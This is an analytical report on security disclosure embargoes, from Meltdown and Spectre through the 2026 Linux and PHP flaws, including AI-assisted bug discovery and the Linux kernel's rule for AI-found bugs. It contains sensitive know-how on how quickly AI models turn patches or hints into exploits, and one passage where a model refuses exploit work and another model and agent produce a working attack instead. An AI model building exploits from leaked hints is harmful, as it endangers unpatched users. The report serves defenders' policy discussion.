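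No company brought in CERT/CC, although it specialises in cases with many vendors. Both CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government team that warns the public about computer security threats, learned of the flaws on 3 January. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies later that month, and the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) sent questions in February. At a hearing on 11 July, the Senate committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

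The companies gave several reasons for this silence. Intel said it had seen no sign of attacks and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the leak came first. Google left the decision to the chip makers. Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said the government could have done nothing to help. Manion disagreed, because agencies that protect hospitals or power systems can prepare accurate advice even if they cannot write a patch. Microsoft's programme for warning qualified governments five days before publication would not have been enough, because the secret came out six days early.

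Congress was angrier because some Chinese companies had known. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel first told a small group of customers that included Alibaba and Lenovo, and Thune said his committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew in advance, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018). At the conference panel, an audience member who said he was one of the Lenovo employees involved said that only about a dozen people at the company had known, all in the United States, and that none had told the Chinese government.

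No public evidence contradicts him, and a large computer maker had a good reason to be inside the embargo. But the order of notification is hard to defend. Intel told foreign companies because they were customers and left out a government whose own computers contained the same chips. Telling governments would have brought a different risk, since intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Intel would also have had to choose which governments to tell. Huang thought well-resourced states had probably learned of the flaws anyway by monitoring the insiders' communications.

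### Was the embargo right?

SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reported that all seven companies told the House they had followed normal industry practice. Intel argued that earlier publication would have let attackers build exploits before fixes existed. Cook made the same point at the panel, asking what would have happened if the news had come out in July, months before any fix was ready. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the vendors had gone too far in guarding against leaks.

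The engineers' recollections contradict Intel's further claim that telling more technology companies would probably not have produced fixes any faster. Cook said that work on the kernel sped up once the x86 maintainers knew. Doerr said that cooperation rose by an order of magnitude after the November meeting, where a Google engineer explained one of Google's Spectre defences to Microsoft and other competitors. Robinson had to press for more Linux companies to be included, and those companies then helped to write the fixes. Intel's claim is more plausible for operators of power grids and hospitals, who could not have written the patches.

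Gleixner (2018), in *Taking a break*, recalled that the Meltdown repair was in reasonably good shape by publication, at least in the main version of Linux, but the Spectre repairs were not. The x86 maintainers had learned of Spectre only 13 days earlier, 203 days after Intel. Gleixner's slides describe three competing sets of Spectre patches, all broken, and a discussion that made no progress for lack of information. Ten days of what he called "panic engineering" followed.

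Corbet blamed the secrecy. Developers could discuss the Meltdown repair in public because they had a cover story for it, but they had none for the Spectre patches, and mentioning speculative execution would have given the flaw away. The public work on Meltdown produced a usable repair but also exposed the flaw, while the secrecy around Spectre limited review of its patches. The comparison suggests that Corbet was right, though Spectre was also the harder problem and its Linux developers started later.

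Many patches outside Linux failed too. Manion's testimony lists some of the damage:

- Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take full control of the machine.
- Other Windows updates stopped some AMD computers from starting, and changes to Windows stopped some antivirus programs from working.

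To avoid that last problem, Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers weeks ahead. Some State Department employees' computers crashed after the updates, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

Lack of time cannot explain all of these failures, since Intel and Microsoft had both known for months. Manion attributed them to the technical difficulty of the repairs and, in some cases, to the short notice. Small test groups may also have contributed, because a patch kept secret can't be tested on the full variety of machines and programs it will have to work with. In a letter to CERT/CC, Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, wrote that companies that must test patches extensively need timely notice (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

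The updates also slowed busy servers, so Manion advised users to weigh the risk before installing them. A cloud company that runs strangers' programs had a strong reason to patch. An individual user might gain little, and the operator of a safety-critical system needed to test the updates thoroughly first. Operators outside the embargo had to decide quickly, without the preparation that Amazon and Microsoft had.

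Nobody has shown that attackers used the flaws before January 2018, but this is only weakly reassuring. Arm told the Senate that it could not detect such attacks, and Corbet had heard rumours that the flaws were for sale before publication. The evidence still supports some period of secrecy, because no repair existed in June and building one took months, but it does not support how Intel divided up the people who had to do the work. Corbet asked what had happened in the roughly three months before groups such as the Linux developers became involved, and the companies did not explain this well in their letters to Congress.

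### The Linux process for hardware flaws

Vendors changed their disclosure practices within months. When researchers found another variant of Spectre in 2018, Arm warned the affected manufacturers about a month before publication and briefed the US Department of Homeland Security in advance. Thune said that several companies had given the government more than a month's notice of new variants.

The next big test for Linux was Foreshadow (also called L1TF), another speculative-execution flaw in Intel processors, which became public on 14 August 2018. Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, wrote that Intel told the kernel developers fairly early this time and let all the parties talk to each other, although bringing in key people such as Kroah-Hartman was still awkward. Kroah-Hartman told eWeek that the developers had received proper notice and had been able to work on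 the fixes together.

Others were less satisfied. Kosina (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, opened a debate among the maintainers by arguing that Meltdown, Spectre and L1TF showed Linux was not ready to handle embargoed issues of this kind. Kosina wrote that the fixes had reached distributors in time, but only through improvised work that did lasting personal and business damage to almost everyone involved. In the same discussion, Lutomirski (2018) put most of the blame for the handling of Meltdown and Spectre on outsiders who had not allowed the developers to follow a sane process.

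Lawyers were one obstacle. Companies wanted every recipient to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but the kernel community is not a legal body and cannot sign one. By 2019 the maintainers had written their own procedure, which Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out:

1. Whoever finds or handles a hardware flaw writes to a small security team through an encrypted address. The team is separate from the one that deals with ordinary Linux bugs.
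2. The team opens an encrypted mailing list for that flaw and names the developers who should hear first. They pledge to keep the secret under a memorandum of understanding.
3. The reporter should list every other organisation that knows or will need to know, so that engineers can work across company lines.
4. The developers can bring in more experts at any point. The reporter has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent.
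5. The developers write and review patches on the private list much as they would in public, and store them in a private repository. They may not use shared company computers for the work.
6. The parties agree on a date, and everyone receives the fixes at the same moment.

A developer who leaks loses access to the current case and all future ones. The documentation describes this as a highly effective deterrent, though that is the community's judgement of its own members. A lawsuit would hardly help a company get a good patch, and this penalty, which has no legal force, would deprive kernel developers of something they value.

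The third and fourth steps address the failures of 2017, when Intel kept the distributors apart and companies needed special approval to add an expert. They raise the risk of a leak in return for better repairs, a trade-off that Manion recommended. Under the procedure, the parties must also keep the embargo as short as the technical work allows and not prolong it for a conference talk. According to Gleixner, embargoes for software flaws in Linux usually last 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Hardware flaws take longer because the kernel developers may have to wait for microcode and for other operating systems.

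Gleixner reported in 2019 that all the major companies had agreed to the process, and the documentation lists contacts at Intel, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and several distributors, this time including Debian. But the process binds only the people who work on the Linux fixes. A chip maker can still give a favoured cloud company early notice through its own channels, and a BSD project or a small host still gets early notice only if the chip maker decides to give it.

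## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: Linux embargoes in 2026

In spring 2026, two serious Linux flaws became public eight days apart, before most distributors had fixes for their users. Distributors had no warning of the first, Copy Fail. The embargo on the second, Dirty Frag, was meant to last five days but lasted only hours. In both cases a fix was already in public code, and anyone who understood the change could identify the flaw from it, as with the Linux patches that exposed Meltdown.

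### Two groups with conflicting rules

The kernel security team receives reports of Linux flaws, brings in the responsible maintainer and gets a fix merged into the main version of Linux, and its work ends there. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026) that the team announces nothing to anyone and has worked this way almost since it began in 2005.

Distributors share secrets through a separate private mailing list, linux-distros, run by the security project Openwall. It has 20 member organisations, including Red Hat, SUSE, Debian, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. These are the main rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*:

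- An embargo may last at most 14 days, and the list prefers fewer than seven.
- Anyone reporting a kernel flaw must tell the kernel security team first, wait for the fix, and only then tell the list.
- Members may use the information only to protect their own users. They may not hint at it or ship an unexplained fix early.
- When the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for outsiders to repair the flaw too.

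The second rule is a problem for kernel flaws. The list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, and the kernel team puts its fixes in public repositories. Openwall therefore makes an exception for recent kernel flaws. Members can stay silent about a fix that anyone can read, in the hope that nobody outside the list recognises the flaw it repairs.

Some researchers have given up trying to satisfy both groups. In March 2026 the security company Qualys said the list had clearly helped with a kernel flaw, because members had tested the patches and prepared updates in advance. But it decided to deal only with the kernel team from then on because the two policies were so different. In *CVE-2026-31431*, a message about Copy Fail, the Openwall developer Solar Designer (2026) quotes the decision and says it is hard to blame other researchers for doing the same.

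### Copy Fail: four weeks in public view

The security company Theori found Copy Fail with its AI tool, Xint Code. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), the scan of the kernel's cryptography code took about an hour and needed a single prompt. The flaw dated from 2017. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine, even from inside a container, a sealed-off environment that cloud companies use to run customers' programs.

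Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel security team on 23 March. Developers merged a fix on 1 April, and the CVE record followed on 22 April. On 29 April Theori published the flaw with a working exploit, and Red Hat and other distributors learned of it at the same time as the public. CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, and Red Hat released its first fix on 4 May. Red Hat received more than 1,300 support cases that month, according to its *Beyond automation* (2026).

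Nobody broke an embargo, although Red Hat counts this among the failures of responsible disclosure. The distributors had never been part of one. Theori told the kernel team, which fixed the flaw in nine days and then had no further duty to keep it secret or warn anyone. Theori could have notified linux-distros once the fix was merged, but the rules of both groups left that choice to the finder.

Kroah-Hartman thought the severity score on this CVE record had given distributors a signal, because his team seldom assigns one. But Solar Designer found that the team had scored 168 kernel flaws on the same Saturday. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. The record was one of 100 that the kernel project published on 22 April, and its description covered only the reversal of an earlier code change.

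For four weeks, anyone could read the fix, but few people could have picked it out from the other kernel changes. This protects users only as long as sorting through those changes is slow. A company or an attacker could find the important patches by running a model over every new one.

Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros directly about a week before publication when the team knows a flaw will attract attention. On 4 May, Kroah-Hartman replied to a similar question that nobody could have seen what was special about Copy Fail until Theori released its exploit. He did not remember whether the original report had included an exploit, because hundreds or thousands of other reports had come in since then.

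### Dirty Frag: an embargo on a published fix

Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported Dirty Frag within about a day of Copy Fail's publication. Dirty Frag combined two flaws in the kernel's networking code and, much like Copy Fail, let an ordinary user take over the machine. The dates below come from Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026), iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* (2026), InfoQ, and messages by Greg KH (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, and Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*.

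| Date | Event | Visible to |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports both flaws to the kernel maintainers | Maintainers |
| 29–30 April | Kim sends patches to the networking developers' mailing list | Everyone |
| 5 May | Date of the fix for the first flaw in the networking developers' repository | Everyone |
| 7 May | Kim sends the details and an exploit to linux-distros, under embargo until 12 May | List members |
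| 7 May | Another developer publishes an exploit for the first flaw | Everyone |
| 7 May | Kim publishes both flaws and his exploit, with the list's agreement | Everyone |
| 8 May | Released kernels contain the first fix; AlmaLinux and Ubuntu have issued patches | Everyone |
| 10 May | Developers fix the second flaw | Everyone |
| 12 May | Planned end of the embargo | |

Red Hat and Kim gave different accounts of what went wrong. Red Hat wrote that somebody had leaked the details early and forced Kim to publish. Kim also described the embargo as broken, but he called the other publisher an unrelated third party who had acted independently.

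That publisher, who uses the name SiCk, gave the second account the same evening. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) wrote that the exploit came from the public fix. Brad Spengler, a security developer, had publicly compared the fix to Copy Fail. SiCk then read the fix, saw what it repaired and built an attack, without contact with anyone on linux-distros or knowledge of 12 May. SiCk apologized to Kim at the end of the message but told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into."

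SiCk's account fits the evidence better. The fix was dated two days before the embargo began, and SiCk's exploit covered only the flaw that this fix repaired. Someone leaking from the list would have had Kim's material on both flaws. SiCk's account covers only one of the exploits then in circulation, so a separate leak is still possible. But the embargo could have failed without one, because it was meant to hide the meaning of a change that a well-known developer had already explained in public.

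SiCk also said that no AI was involved. That weakens Himanshu Anand's use of Dirty Frag as evidence that language models have made disclosure windows obsolete, because a skilled person reading patches was enough, as had been true for years.

Ending the embargo early did the most harm by exposing the second flaw, which SiCk had not published and no released kernel had fixed as of 8 May. Kim's full release, made at the list's request, gave administrators a full warning and instructions for switching off the affected parts of the kernel, but it also gave attackers a complete exploit. Switching those parts off also disabled some secure network connections and a file-sharing system. Waiting might have kept the second flaw from attackers for a few more days, though Kim's patch for it was already on a public mailing list. On 11 May Microsoft reported limited attacks that may have used Dirty Frag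 or Copy Fail.

The 5 May fix accidentally opened another flaw, Fragnesia, which had been exploitable for about nine days, according to an analysis by Kim that Solar Designer forwarded on 13 May. The first proposed repair for Fragnesia missed some variants. The mistake in the 5 May fix predated the embargo, so the early publication did not cause it, but it shows why distributors want time to test a patch before they ship it.

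### Probes ten minutes after a fix

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web library cohttp for the programming language OCaml, received a private report through the trading firm Jane Street. It described a flaw that someone had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Madhavapeddy opened a public request for others to review the fix, and within about ten minutes his own website was receiving probes that matched the flaw. Such a review normally takes a few days, with a release a week or two later.

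*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) concludes that automated watchers were following public repositories. The timing of the probes is suggestive, but scanners have long sent probes of this general kind to web servers, and only a comparison with the site's ordinary traffic could tie these to the fix.

Madhavapeddy's experiment is more persuasive. Before publishing the fix, Madhavapeddy gave AI models the affected code and a rough idea of the type of problem. Claude Fable refused because of its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and Madhavapeddy's agent produced a working attack on a local server in under a minute. An attacker with a leaked hint, such as a question on a mailing list, would not have needed the patch.

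A 2024 test by Fang and colleagues, cited by Madhavapeddy, points in the same direction. An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. The sample is tiny and newer models need less help, but the gap suggests how much members can weaken an embargo by revealing only the general subject of a flaw. Project Zero's notices about new reports are vaguer than CVE descriptions, since they name a product but not a type of flaw.

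### Should maintainers embargo what AI can find?

The day before Theori published Copy Fail, Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, which supports open-source cloud software, started a mailing-list discussion about what language models mean for embargoes. Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

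A day later, Stanley gave mostly practical reasons. The projects already had a 90-day limit, but so many reports were arriving that coordinators were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were using public AI services to write the fixes, which might expose the details. If reports were public from the start, many more people could help.

Colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from customers' prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than any of the embargoes. They also pointed out that the services cost money, so "anyone can find it" means anyone willing to pay. Stanley settled on a moderate position, to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

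Greg Dahlman, who replied to Stanley's first message, wanted to know how a flaw had been found before deciding whether to embargo it. Finding it with a small model on a home computer suggests that many others could find it too, while a search that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars does not. Dahlman added that AI had made flaws cheaper to find but had not helped as much with fixing them, and that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without reducing their work. Copy Fail would have been hard to judge by how it was found, because the scan took an hour but Theori used its own specialised tool.

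Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, went further than Stanley in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argued that maintainers used to owe finders a prompt response in return for two scarce things, insight and confidentiality, but that maintainers and attackers can now both get the insight from a model. In his view, the hard part is now deciding which of the model's findings are real, and a stranger's report does little to help with that. Valsorda conceded that not everyone yet had access to such models but expected open ones to catch up within one to three months.

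This argument is convincing about insight but less so about confidentiality. If attackers also struggle to tell real flaws from false ones, as Valsorda thinks, a confirmed flaw with a working exploit is still worth hiding from them.

Secrecy also makes repairs harder for the people doing them. Josh Bressers's *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026) describes a volunteer who cannot use the public repository, run the usual automated tests or ask the community for a review. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgets one of the many steps. Bressers praises curl, a widely used data-transfer program, for moving reports of low and medium severity to its public bug tracker, but admits that the benefits are speculation so far. The complaint is older than AI bug-hunting. Red Hat's *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) had already called for a more open process.

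By 2026 Red Hat was more concerned with defending coordination. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), a post on the company's blog, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the practical case that people still have to confirm each finding, assess its effects, test the fix and tell operators what to do. Red Hat sells much of this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but its 1,300 support cases are evidence that customers needed the help.

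Security companies also use the embargo period. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how the writer's employer, the security firm Semgrep, used less than a day's notice of a serious flaw to add detection to its product and write to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

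### The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

On 6 May, a day before the Dirty Frag embargo failed, Linus Torvalds proposed a rule that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public. Willy Tarreau, who was revising the kernel's reporting instructions, had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed with Torvalds about "99.9%" of cases but wanted an exception for researchers who had done unusual work with the tool, which was difficult because most reporters believed they had done such work.

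Torvalds also complained that reporters cannot see what others have sent to a private list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Maintainers were spending their time on duplicates and pointing people to fixes merged weeks earlier.

Kroah-Hartman supported the rule, partly because of the duplicates and partly because he believed that AI companies feed the output back into their models. The first reason is much stronger, because new data takes time to reach a model. Joshua Peisach objected in *Documentation* (2026) that most people have not looked for a bug just because anyone could find it, and that announcing it brings it to their attention. Peisach gave the example of Dirty Frag, which got its own website before it had a full set of patches.

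The maintainers adopted a version of Torvalds's rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It omits the exception Tarreau wanted, for reporters who have good reasons to think that nobody else knows about the bug.

Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that, under the rule, the finder posts the fix publicly but sends the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, to the maintainers privately. The description of the fix leaves out how to exploit the flaw. Public patches also go through automated tests that a secret patch would miss. For other security bugs, seven days is now the usual limit on secrecy.

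Withholding the reproducer helps only if outsiders need time to write their own. SiCk wrote one within two days of the date on the fix, and Madhavapeddy's agent wrote one for a simpler flaw in less than a minute. The maintainers accept that risk because they think others are probably working on an exploit already. If so, an embargo would mainly delay the repair.

### What the attack records can settle

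The median time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's catalogue has stayed between two and five days since 2022. If AI had made it much easier to turn a disclosure into an attack, that time should have fallen, so this is evidence against the claim that attackers have already transformed their methods. It is much weaker evidence about embargoes, because they operate before a flaw has a public CVE record.

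How quickly Copy Fail appears to have been exploited depends on the starting point. CISA listed it 30 days after the public fix, 9 days after the CVE record and 2 days after Theori's exploit. By the catalogue measure, exploitation looks slower than usual, although attackers followed the exploit almost at once. An attacker who had recognised the fix in early April would have had three weeks before the record appeared. If such early attacks were becoming common, a growing share of flaws should reach the catalogue on or before the day of their record. That share has not grown either, though it would not include undetected attacks.

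Madhavapeddy relies instead on Mandiant's estimate that in 2025 the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Faster reading of patches cannot explain why the average attack came before the patch. The estimate would fit attackers finding flaws while they are still secret, which supports Valsorda's view of confidentiality. However, most of the fall in the average time from patch to attack came too early for AI to be the cause.

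The demonstrations are stronger evidence of what attackers could do. Besides Mythos Preview's browser exploits, Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time of each release. Madhavapeddy also cites two real-world cases in which the first attempted attacks came 9 and 20 hours after the public advisories came out. None of this shows how often attackers succeed, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

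Users are slow to patch. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, and a study in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual ones. With delays this long, most users are exposed whether an exploit takes two days or two hours.

The distributors' own delay is easier to shorten, and private notice clearly helps with that, even when others could find the flaw. Red Hat released its first Copy Fail update five days after the exploit and three days after CISA listed the flaw. With a week's warning, it could plausibly have released the update on the day Theori published. Stanley and Valsorda's argument about rediscovery does not remove that benefit, but distributors need the notice before somebody explains the public fix. They got notice of Dirty Frag two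 days after the fix. Under the kernel's new rule, they will see the fix for an AI-found bug at the same time as everyone else.

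## PHP2Shell and Java4Shell: two AI-found flaws with many parties to warn

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. The security firm Calif found them using OpenAI's tools. In autumn 2026, a group that grew to nearly 100 vendors worked under an embargo much longer than Dirty Frag's. The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, but details started to leak two days before the planned release, and one member of the group then shipped the fix early. Four weeks later, Calif published a comparable flaw in Java, also found with OpenAI's tools, and that release went smoothly.

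### A bug that nobody could exploit in 2024

PHP builds web pages on the server, so a flaw in PHP itself can give a stranger control of that server. The two flaws were in its memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, the first flaw could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory. Where PHP ran inside the Apache web server, anyone could trigger this with a web request, and testers took over such a server under its default settings. The second flaw let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

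PHP's developers had known about part of this for two years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit by the security firm Quarkslab in 2024. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder of open-source software, commissioned the audit. While fixing one of the issues Quarkslab found, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The team suspected it could be exploited but couldn't find a way.

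The developers drafted several repairs. Each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a site, or forced changes on many extensions that other people maintain. The security team needed consensus but could not agree on which drawback to accept, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". By its account, officials kept trying and never settled on a repair, though *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that they decided against acting in 2024.

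Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's security programme for open-source software. Twelve days later it reported that the old memory problem let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, as did OpenAI on 18 September. OpenAI's account of the response, *Patch the Planet*, states that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz found both flaws independently. According to Greig, Calif has credited another researcher with the original discovery and exploit.

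Three organisations reported the same fault within two weeks. They were not a random sample of searchers, since Calif was working inside OpenAI's programme. But the second report arrived on the same day as the first, and reports of Spectre and Meltdown had also clustered together.

The faulty code was more than a decade old, but between 2024 and 2026 an attack the developers could only theorise about became practical. A new model can therefore endanger users through old bugs that maintainers have set aside as harmless, as well as through bugs it discovers. Early access to such a model would help maintainers retest those old bugs, but would not guarantee that they recognise the full danger. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, yet it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

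### Who needed a warning

The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from somebody else. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an interview with the engineer who handled communication for the PHP side. Dusch explained that a fix has to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the ready-made images on Docker Hub, and then through images that people have built on top of those. Because the flaws were serious, the team also helped prepare fixes for PHP versions that the project no longer supports.

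The PHP team did not know whom to contact at some of the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached those hosts. The team also worked with Cloudflare and other makers of web application firewalls, which block malicious traffic before it reaches a site. These companies could not repair PHP, but they could prepare filtering rules before release day to protect sites that were slow to patch. Intel's basic rule for Spectre and Meltdown was to tell those who could help with the repair, which would have excluded the firewall makers.

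Patching was likely to be slow. According to Greig, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them had versions that no longer receive updates, and only 85,000 had the latest release available before the emergency patches. Version numbers are a rough guide, because distributors often add security fixes to an older version without renumbering it. Cisco's security group Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. For those systems, the filtering rules were the only protection anyone could prepare during the embargo.

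The repair was slow because the same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP, and missing any of them would have meant another emergency release. Several developers worked on it full time from 11 August, eventually through weekends and around the clock, and the patches came out 71 days after Calif's report.

That is within the 90 days Project Zero currently allows, but it would miss both of the shorter deadlines the team has announced. Under the 60-day rule, the details would have come out on 10 October, eleven days before the patches. Under the 30-day rule, they would have come out on 10 September, before OpenAI had even reported its last attack routes. PHP2Shell would be a strong candidate for one of Project Zero's rare exceptions. But the PHP team had been discussing possible repairs since 2024 without agreeing on one. A firm deadline then might have forced a decision, if anyone had known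 the bug was serious enough to set one.

### The last five days

The embargo broke down in stages. The table draws on the Foundation's timeline of the leak, as quoted on developer Simon Willison's blog, and on Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Its report of an early attack comes from InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and the actual release time comes from a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

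| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells the distributor Chainguard that something is coming in PHP; Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers of both flaws circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming release earlier than planned |
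| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software images that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 13:40 | The PHP project releases the patches |
| 22 October, 14:00 | Original release time |

The first leak contained the two CVE numbers, a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of the correct 9.2. It included no technical details, but it revealed that PHP had a serious problem. In response, the project confirmed this publicly and brought the release forward by a day. It could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, was one of the packagers who had to hurry.

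Calif's video did more damage. It showed the exploit working against several targets and revealed more details, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The Foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to reconstruct the attack. As with Kaminsky's DNS flaw, the worst leak came from insiders who published by accident.

By Tuesday night people were posting what they said were working exploits, and Willison warned readers about them on Wednesday. The PHP team monitored several and found none that worked. Dusch said that several of the posted demonstrations worked only against a specially modified container and had no effect on the standard one.

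These failures are modest evidence that secrecy was still useful. Anyone with a good model knew where to look during the nearly 23 hours between the first leak and the patches. No publicly posted attack from that time is known to have worked, though a competent attacker would have had no reason to post one.

### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard had received the patch in advance, like other distributors, so that its users could update at the moment of disclosure. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, later apologised to the PHP maintainers for the extra stress but defended the decision to publish early. Barnes reports three reasons:

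- Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt.
- Much about the coming fixes was already public.
- Several security vendors in the disclosure group had, by Lorenc's account, confirmed that attackers were using exploits.

Lorenc added that the coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that Chainguard made the fixed images available to everyone, including non-customers.

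Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation who wrote its statement, disputed the third reason. He said the vendors had reported people probing PHP and trying to exploit it, but that there had been "no confirmed exploits". He also said Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc said he notified the group immediately. Both could be true if Lorenc wrote to other members of the group and not to the maintainers, but neither man has said exactly who was told what, or when.

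The attempts did happen. Amazon recorded them, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies also saw them before the patches came out. Nobody has shown that any succeeded. Amazon's observation is the hardest to explain, because it came three days before the CVE numbers leaked. Someone outside the group may have found the flaw, someone inside may have disclosed it, or a participant may have been testing a defence.

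Lorenc had a reasonable case for everyone releasing earlier. Barnes, who runs a PHP news site and sides with the maintainers, argues that embargoes would be impossible if probing were enough to end them, because someone is always probing. Every web server does receive ordinary scans, but attempts on a particular unpublished flaw suggest that people outside the embargo already know about it. And if a group waits for a confirmed successful attack before releasing, at least one system will already have been compromised.

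He had a weaker case for one company releasing early. Chainguard's users gained about six hours. Everyone else had to wait while attackers could study the finished fix in Chainguard's images, and Anand had needed only 30 minutes to turn a patch into an exploit, though a simpler one. The rules of the Linux distributors' list forbid this kind of early release. If Lorenc is right that the flaw was easy to find, attackers learned less from the images than the Foundation fears. But in that case the urgent step was to persuade the PHP team to release sooner, and Adermann says the team had repeatedly reviewed the date as new information came in.

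No evidence has emerged that anyone used those six hours to attack a PHP site. The greater harm may be to the next embargo. Distributors that keep to an agreed date will remember that a competitor released its fix first, and maintainers may become less willing to share patches early.

Lorenc also said that Chainguard had been handling hundreds of disclosures like this one every day for three months. Even if many were minor, a company with that many secrets has to decide quickly and often whether each is still secret. CERT/CC's leak calculation uses a fixed chance of a slip for each party, but that chance probably grows when the same parties must keep many embargoes at once.

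### The mass attack that did not come

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many did so before the patches arrived, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package, and how to check that it was installed.

Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that mass website hacks had been "largely averted". The PHP project published a further advisory on 23 October about a related weakness, but Dusch called it minor, and the protective setting it recommended was already in the first advisory.

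Several things could explain the result. Distributors had fixes ready, firewall companies had prepared rules, and worried operators could switch their sites off. The attack may also have been harder to reproduce than the headlines suggested, as the failed demonstrations indicate. Nobody has determined how much each factor contributed. But the fixes and firewall rules came directly from the embargo, and preparing them took weeks of private notice that a release in August would not have allowed. Operators could switch their sites off because the early announcement gave them a night to prepare, although it also alerted attackers.

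### OpenAI's five-stage framework

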